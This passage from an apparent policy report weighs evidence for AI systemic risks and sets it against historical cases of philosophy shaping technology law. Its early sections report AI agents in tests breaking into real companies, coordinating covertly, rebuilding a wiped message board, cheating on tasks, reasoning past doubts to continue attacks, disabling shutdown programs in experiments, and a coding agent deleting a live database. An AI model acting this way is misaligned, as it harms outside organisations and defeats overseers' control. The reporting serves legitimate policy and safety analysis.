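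OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the security staff rebuilt the software that the agents were misusing, after it had crashed under the load. This erased the messages, whose significance the staff had not grasped. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

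Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

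In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search. It had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular also ran these tests and that the fictional target again shared a real company's name. Gemini stopped once it recognised the companies were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the companies suffered no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment.

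In a different case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models internet access. The instructions identified the networks to attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of them involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

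There are probably other cases that nobody has disclosed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Soares writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the European Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, another public software library.

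### Cyber offence

Some people fear that AI will let attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, causing hospitals, banks or power grids to fail. Smaller harms of this kind are well documented. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. That November it described a campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got into a small number of the targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

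These are a company's reports about its own product, and outside security researchers complained that the second one gave them too little to check. That report also described a limitation: Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. But attacks of this kind have evidently continued, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cyber operations among the seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

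Criminals extorted money from hospitals long before they had chatbots, so AI-assisted crime does not by itself show how much AI adds. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, because OpenAI's models found and combined previously unknown flaws in a working technology company's software without seeing its source code, which most criminals cannot do. The models at Anthropic used only basic techniques against weak defences, so those cases show that an agent can do damage unsupervised but give little evidence of how skilled it is.

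Anthropic had already treated Mythos as unusually dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had called the model "strikingly capable" at hacking and released it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Restricting the release meant turning away customers, so the claim was probably not just advertising, though companies do sometimes exaggerate the power of their products.

A long power cut across a whole region, or the failure of many hospitals at once, is still an extrapolation. Defenders have the same technology as attackers, and Hugging Face used AI agents to help detect the attack and open models to reconstruct it. Most criminals also want money, so they have little reason to destroy the systems they attack. Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers more than it helps defenders repair their systems. The size of the danger is therefore uncertain, but a legislator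 who wants evidence of harm before acting already has a demonstrated case.

### Loss of control

The agents at OpenAI meet part of the definition of loss of control, because for a time people could neither direct nor correct them. For more than a week in July they pursued a plan nobody had given them, without the knowledge of the people responsible. Security staff wiped the agents' message board, but this failed to correct them because they soon rebuilt it, though the staff didn't know what they were correcting. When OpenAI found out and began to end the test runs, it was able to do so, and nothing in the company's account suggests the agents resisted.

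This was therefore a real but temporary loss of control. OpenAI describes it a little more cautiously, calling it a "warning shot" and saying that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

Poor containment made the intrusion possible. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests, and it later found that the public version's settings could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company had a system that monitored the reasoning models write down as they work, but no such system was running on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

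OpenAI also looked into why the agents bypassed the weak safeguards. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. According to Fortune, the experts who built the test suspected that a few tasks were impossible. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they went on because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

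The attack is hard to describe as a misunderstood task, because some agents questioned it. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused because the instructions did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents declined to take part because they judged it unethical.

The incident partly supports the philosophical argument about shutdown, which also predicts that AI systems will try to acquire access and resources because these are useful for most goals. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and took control of computers to pass an exam, and some stopped their own tasks to gather whatever might help the group. But they showed no sign of trying to avoid being switched off.

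Researchers have separately tested whether models resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program even when told to allow it, in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions said that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The models seem to have been too intent on finishing the task. An operator who needs to stop a machine may not care why it resists, but excessive persistence is probably easier to train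 away than a drive to survive.

In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it no longer trusted that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the record of the Mythos 5 attack and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It called this biased reasoning, and it described the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task as recklessness. It also conceded that it should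 not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

The misunderstanding was real at first, but the model's reasoning prolonged it. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The copy really was a simulation, and the newer models described it as one before acting, so the figures may overstate what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

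The research model that stopped on its own is also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually kept attacking, so the company thinks it may have stopped by luck. The same doubt applies to Google's three cases. They look most like a misunderstood task in a badly sealed environment, and Gemini did stop, but Google has not said how often the model would stop if the same situation arose again.

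The British tests are the hardest to explain as an accident, because the connection was deliberate and the instructions set limits. Mythos 5 overstepped those limits in about one run in five. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but the lower one may partly reflect how rarely a model in a closed test came across anything real to attack.

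Other evidence concerns how confident anyone can be that a catastrophe is not imminent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that their known faults would do little expected harm, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed a severe, pervasive fault. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

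METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, checked this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

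The review was light and based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions. A reassurance based on models' limited ability stops being valid as models improve. In November, after getting much more access to Anthropic's data, METR looked at the related risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

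No AI system is known to have kept itself running outside its developer's computers while people tried to stop it. A system would need computing power and money to do so for long, and it would have to stay hidden or keep moving. Legislators can now treat a brief loss of control as documented, but they still depend on argument to assess the risk of a lasting one. Several premises of that argument now have better evidence.

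### Harmful manipulation

The Code addresses strategic distortion, but most of the evidence is about persuasion. Persuasion need not be manipulative, and there is nothing wrong with a chatbot changing someone's mind with accurate facts.

Models are persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective, and instructing it to use a better strategy made it up to 27 per cent more effective. The methods that worked best filled the conversation with factual claims but also tended to make those claims less accurate, and this trade-off is the study's strongest link to manipulation.

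In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because participants in most such experiments only report an opinion and don't have to give up any money.

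A company or government that wanted to influence a whole population would probably do it covertly, through a chatbot that people already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

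The two results are compatible. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue, while one that debates openly can present its whole case at once. But researchers usually pay people to sit through that debate, and a voter at home can leave. The strongest effects therefore come from conversations that a manipulator would struggle to arrange on a large scale. Waiting for the subject to come up would be easy to arrange, but it had little effect.

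A shift of 1 point could decide a very close election, so the covert result doesn't prove that covert persuasion is safe. But changing someone's opinion about one policy may not change their vote, and other parties would also be campaigning, perhaps with their own chatbots. The experiment also tested only one policy and one style of covert argument. A company that controlled a popular assistant could choose which facts to mention on hundreds of subjects for years, and an experiment lasting a few weeks can't measure the effect of that.

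People do attempt such manipulation, and influence operations are another of the seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic reports disrupting. But nobody has shown that AI-written messages changed the outcome of a national election. For now, the evidence supports rules on concealed or deceptive persuasion more than it supports the fear that AI will take over public opinion.

### Chemical and biological weapons

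The fear is that a model could give someone without expert training enough help to make a weapon that kills thousands of people. The danger exists without AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, after its attempts to use biological agents had failed. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its failures suggest that knowledge from books was not enough. Researchers therefore want to know how much more a person can do with a model than with an internet search, and whether the model also helps with hands-on work.

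Models help people a lot with written biological tasks. In May 2025 Anthropic published a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give real help to an attacker, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison, using several models, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with access to the models were about four times as accurate on biological problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

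The results are much weaker in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on harmless exercises that stood in for the stages of work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

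This trial does not show that AI is useless to an attacker, although sceptics can cite it. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit across the whole sequence. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, and its participants were beginners. A trained biologist who already has the manual skill might gain more from a model's advice, or might hardly need it.

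There is no known case of a chemical or biological attack that succeeded because of an AI model. Anthropic includes biological misuse in its list of disrupted activity, so some people have evidently sought such help, but building a weapon takes much more than asking for help. There is less public research on chemical weapons than on biological ones.

A legislator therefore has good evidence that models pass on relevant knowledge, weak evidence that this knowledge helps beginners in practice, and no evidence from a real attack. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models, more people and some trained biologists would reduce the uncertainty before any attack occurs.

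### Failures in infrastructure

Many critics of the systemic-risk rules share Hugging Face's view that immature AI in essential services is a more realistic danger than rogue AI. The risk from immature AI should face the same test as the other risks.

A run of outages in November 2026 seemed to fit the prediction, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press examined the possible connection with AI in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage.

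The closest connection between AI and an outage is indirect. AI models have found so many software flaws that organisations are rushing to repair them, and a hasty repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. If that is right, AI contributed by finding flaws effectively, which is nearly the opposite of what Hugging Face had predicted.

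Some smaller cases are clearer. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing, though he later recovered the data. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let an AI coding agent make changes and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the engineers for giving the agent too much access and said only one service in part of China was affected.

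These accidents would become a systemic failure only if many organisations suffered the same fault at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, suggests how that could happen. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The overlap was greatest among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A hospital that buys a second model as a check on the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. The finding also weakens the view that shared flaws are unrelated to advanced capabilities, which matters for whether such a failure would count as systemic under the AI Act.

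AI models have given wrong answers to test questions, but nobody has yet traced a large infrastructure failure to a fault in one. The risk of such a failure is therefore at least as speculative as loss of control, which critics often treat as fanciful. But engineers know a great deal about how outages spread. The CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, and an AI agent could plausibly write the next update that does so. A critic who accepts that reasoning can't consistently reject the other risks merely because the large-scale harm hasn't happened yet.

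| Risk | Observed harm | Demonstrated capability | Argument only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Theft and extortion with AI's help; break-ins during tests | Breaking into a technology company through previously unknown flaws | Long failures of power grids or many hospitals |
| Loss of control | Several days of unauthorised activity, which ended when people intervened | Escaping isolation, coordinating without permission and, in experiments, disabling a shutdown program | A system that people cannot stop |
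| Harmful manipulation | Attempted influence campaigns, with no proven effect on a population | Large changes of opinion in open conversations, very small ones from covert persuasion | A changed election or a lasting distortion of public opinion |
| Chemical and biological weapons | No known attack that succeeded because of AI | Much better answers and plans from novices, with no clear benefit in the laboratory | A mass-casualty attack that would have failed without AI |
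| Infrastructure failure | Lost data and limited outages | Different models making the same mistakes | Simultaneous collapse of essential services because of a shared fault |

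## Has philosophical argument shaped technology law before?

Philosophical argument has shaped technology law before. It has worked best when it helped legislators choose values or clarify concepts, and less well when used to predict what a technology would do. No experiment can refute the value judgment that human embryos deserve some protection, but events could disprove the prediction that a capable machine would resist being switched off. Four cases from Britain, the United States, the EU and Germany illustrate both kinds of argument.

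### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a laboratory, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16 people to propose rules. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and the other members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

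In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee conceded that nobody can prove a matter of ultimate value, and that adding up costs and benefits would not settle whether embryo research was right. But it found that people generally wanted some limit, though they disagreed about where to set it.

Much of the public argument was about when life begins or when an embryo becomes a person. The committee thought these questions looked factual but mixed facts with moral judgements, so it declined to answer them and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. This was its main philosophical contribution, and it let people who would never agree about personhood reach a compromise. The majority decided that an embryo deserved some protection, though less than a child. Scientists could use one only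 under licence, for work they could not do in another way, and for a limited time.

The committee acknowledged that an embryo develops continuously and that no stage matters more than the others, so biology did not supply the time limit for embryo research. But the committee wanted a precise rule to calm public anxiety. People who thought that only pain mattered could accept research until about the 22nd day, when the beginnings of the nervous system form. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, and the British Medical Association suggested 14. The committee chose 14, just before the usual appearance of the primitive streak, a ridge of cells that marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, which makes it hard to call it one individual and gives a reason, though not a proof, for choosing 14 days over 17.

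Seven members of the committee dissented. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. Petitioners soon began quoting the committee, and in one petition (Hansard, 1984) they welcomed its statement that the embryo's status should be set out in legislation. Parliament was also divided. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned almost all research on embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later the House voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

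The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, starting on the day the egg and sperm are mixed and excluding any time in storage. An inspector can therefore enforce the rule by checking dates in a laboratory's records, without taking a view on personhood.

The committee's forecasts held up less well than its moral line. It thought it would be "some considerable time" before doctors could test embryos for inherited disease by removing a cell, but a London team reported the first pregnancies after such a test in 1990. The Act banned one method of cloning, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an embryo's cell. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 instead replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. In 2001 the High Court ruled that the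 Act did not cover embryos made this way, and within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against cloning babies. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002 and the House of Lords later upheld that decision, but the episode shows how easily legislators can ban the wrong version of a technique that doesn't exist yet.

According to BioNews' *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*, a parliamentary committee that later reviewed the Act similarly found that Warnock's foundations were still sound but that the Act was struggling to keep up with technology. The legal scholar Emma Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, also thinks the report has held up over time.

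The limit may have lasted partly because it restricted little research in practice. Nobody managed to grow human embryos for close to 14 days until 2016. Now that researchers can increasingly grow them for longer, the HFEA, the regulator that the Act created, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

### The Asilomar conference

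In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. Although nothing like this had happened, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers in July 1974 to suspend certain experiments, and they did. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume the experiments.

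Biologists, not philosophers, made the argument for caution, which consisted of a scenario and a prediction. The Asilomar Conference admitted in its summary statement that its members knew almost nothing about whether bacteria carrying recombinant DNA could infect animals or survive outside a laboratory. Some of its classifications rested on plausible reasoning alone. For example, the conference treated DNA from mammals and birds as more dangerous than DNA from frogs because mammal and bird DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

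The scientists turned these guesses into instructions by matching the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
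| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Making the more dangerous bacteria resistant to further antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

They wanted researchers to postpone a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins. They also insisted that anyone relying on weakened bacteria for safety test that the bacteria were actually weak.

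The classifications were provisional. The conference wanted strict standards at first, which scientists would relax or tighten as they learned more, and it listed the research needed to make those decisions. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference* (2018), the conference's guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, and a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants. In one later experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

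The history of recombinant DNA research gives sceptics of AI legislation some support. Scientists debated the hazard while their research advanced, and Congress considered several bills but passed none, so the early fears were not written into national law. But the scientists accepted restrictions without waiting for somebody to fall ill, and those who broke the NIH guidelines risked losing their grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which is one reason Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own law in 1977.

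The Asilomar precautions were probably stricter than necessary for most experiments, but researchers learned this partly from the tests that the conference had asked for, so the later relaxation does not show that the precautions were pointless. The conference also left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Those questions depended more on values, and the biologists had no special authority to answer them.

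### "Electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on who should pay for damage caused by robots. Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and lists six options for the Commission to study. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Parliament did not endorse the idea outright, and wrote that for the time being a human had to be responsible.

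The concept has a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and be sued, though nobody thinks a company is conscious. The members of Parliament combined this concept with a prediction that once robots learned from experience and made their own decisions, it would no longer be possible to identify anyone who had to pay under the traditional rules.

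The prediction was doubtful even under the law as the resolution described it, because courts could hold a manufacturer or owner strictly liable, without proof of carelessness. If a robot lawnmower hits a neighbour's car, a court applying strict liability doesn't need to know why the machine steered that way. An electronic person would also have no money to pay damages unless people gave it some. The resolution's other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could pay the neighbour without giving the robot legal personhood.

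Nobody wrote a test that an official could use to check which robots were sophisticated enough to qualify. The resolution did propose features for defining a "smart robot", including autonomy, the ability to adapt its behaviour and "at least a minor physical support". The legislators correctly foresaw machines that would act on their own, but assumed they would have bodies. The physical requirement would probably have excluded the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, because those were only software.

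In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They thought it exaggerated what robots could do, owed too much to science fiction and would help manufacturers escape responsibility. Joanna Bryson, who defends ordinary product law, had already warned with two legal scholars that an electronic person could work like a shell company, taking the blame with no money to pay. Several EU product laws already applied to robots, according to a reply to Parliament's request reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

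The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 Parliament itself called legal personality for AI unnecessary, because almost everything an AI system does results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it. The EU later extended its law on defective products to software instead. Philosophical argument helped both to launch the idea and to defeat it, since the objections about responsibility were partly philosophical. Parliament's original resolution was also only a request, so critics could expose the idea's weaknesses before it became law.

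### Germany's rule for driverless cars

Since the British philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram in 1967, philosophers have argued about whether a driver may steer towards one person to avoid killing five. A driverless car whose brakes fail might be in a similar situation, and its programmers would have to decide in advance what it should do.

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The ninth rule bans any distinction between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

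The commission took this value from the German constitution. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that, under the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, nobody may treat a person as a mere means, and all people are of equal worth. A law that let an algorithm choose between lives might therefore seem to approve of valuing them unequally. In 2006 the constitutional court had relied on human dignity to strike down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board.

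The German commission put people's equal worth first, and a survey of public opinion would have produced a different rule. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare, and they tended to favour the young over the old.

The commission admitted that the scenario was speculative. No car in 2017 had enough information to predict reliably whom it would injure in a crash. But the case for the ban doesn't depend on how often such choices occur. The ban tells programmers in advance what they may not do if such a choice arises, and it imposes almost no burden if none ever does.

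The German government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, then included the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, and it became law that July. The ban applies when a car's accident-avoidance system can't avoid endangering one life or another. The system must also give human life the highest priority. The manufacturer has to describe the system and make a binding declaration that it complies, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority then grants an operating permit.

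This makes the rule checkable, but not perfectly. An engineer can find out whether a program uses age as an input, but it is harder to find out whether one trained on examples brakes differently for short pedestrians, and so treats children differently without estimating their age.

Legislators took up only the easier part of the commission's ninth rule. The rule also prohibited trading victims off against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It isn't obvious how a programmer could reconcile the two if a car had to hit either one person or five. The bill's requirements for accident avoidance omit the ban on trading off victims. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) concludes that the law doesn't handle unavoidable accidents well. Christoph Lütge had sat on the commission.

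The EU included the same ban in its 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles, but it applies to few cars on German roads yet, so it has had little chance to affect a real crash. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that manufacturers had not introduced such vehicles in significant numbers by May 2026, though some planned to launch robotaxis that year. It identifies the lack of internationally agreed rules as the main obstacle, and nothing suggests that the ethical ban slowed the industry.

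### Does the pattern apply to AI risk?

Britain and Germany fit the pattern best. Legislators in both countries used an argument about values to decide what people may do, and wrote a rule that officials could apply without forecasting anything. Such a rule avoids the courts' objection to mere conjecture because it doesn't rest on an uncertain claim about harm.

The other two cases are more complicated. Electronic personhood was a concept as well as a prediction, and it failed partly because critics thought the concept was bad. Philosophers can confuse a legal question as easily as clarify it. At Asilomar, people acted on predictions they had little evidence for, several of which were too gloomy. The rules they adopted were still defensible, because they could test the predictions and had arranged to change the rules. An argument about what might happen can therefore justify a temporary precaution,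 provided somebody is looking for evidence that would justify ending it.

Value judgments are also hard to separate from facts and predictions. The 14-day limit depends partly on a fact about when embryos can split into twins. Some members of Warnock's committee presented a prediction as a moral argument. They argued that scientists who were allowed to create embryos for research would use more and more of them for less and less valuable work.

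In 1984, most people in the embryo debate accepted the same facts about embryos but disagreed about their moral significance. Almost everybody today agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about how likely AI is to cause it and whether a law would help. Warnock's method of setting aside an unanswerable question and asking how people ought to behave can't establish that likelihood. It is better suited to other questions the AI Act raises, such as how much risk the public should have to accept, or whether discrimination deserves as much attention as loss of control.

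A lasting line is also harder to draw for AI. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research still marks the same stage of development as it did in 1990, because embryos develop no faster now. The AI Act's computation threshold is just as precise, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation. A legislator who copied the British rule by setting a precise number could end up with one that is easy to check but no longer marks anything important.

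The Asilomar approach is harder to apply to AI. The biologists' reassuring results remained useful because other laboratories went on using similar bacteria. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next, which may have abilities the first lacked. The NIH could relax its rules as evidence accumulated, while an AI regulator might have to tighten them. The biologists of 1974 also had less money at stake than AI companies do, and they stopped their experiments, whereas no leading AI laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

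A less famous clause in Germany's law on driverless cars offers a closer parallel. It requires that a human supervisor be able to deactivate the driving function at any time, after which the car must bring itself to a safe state. This turns the idea of human control into a requirement that an inspector can test. A regulator could similarly test whether a company can shut down an AI agent running on the company's own computers. The test would reveal less about an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, which is the case that worries people most.

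Four cases can show that legislators are able to turn a moral argument into an enforceable rule, but not how often they succeed. These four are well known and have clear outcomes, whereas most philosophical proposals that failed left little record. It is also unclear what counts as success. Someone who believes that an embryo has the same right to life as a child will regard Britain's 14-day limit as a mistake that has lasted more than 35 years. The argument for that limit was also not enough by itself, since an American government ethics board proposed the same limit in 1979 and Congress never enacted it.

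## How have lawmakers outside the EU drawn the line?

California and New York have passed laws on AI catastrophes, which both define by the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage. Neither law lets officials block a model because they think it is dangerous. Both require developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, so the states can enforce them without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

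### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Its list of "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The bill did not define how many casualties counted as "mass".

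Developers would have had to assess their models, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have needed to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled.

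The ban on unreasonable risk was the most demanding part of SB 1047. Judges often decide whether somebody took an unreasonable risk, but usually after an accident, when they know what went wrong. Under the bill, a judge might have had to decide this about a model that had not hurt anyone. Shortly before passing the bill, legislators softened it by reserving the largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation.

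People worried about extinction from AI helped bring about the bill. One sponsor was the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. But the bill's duties concerned weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, so a court could have applied them without considering whether AI might end humanity.

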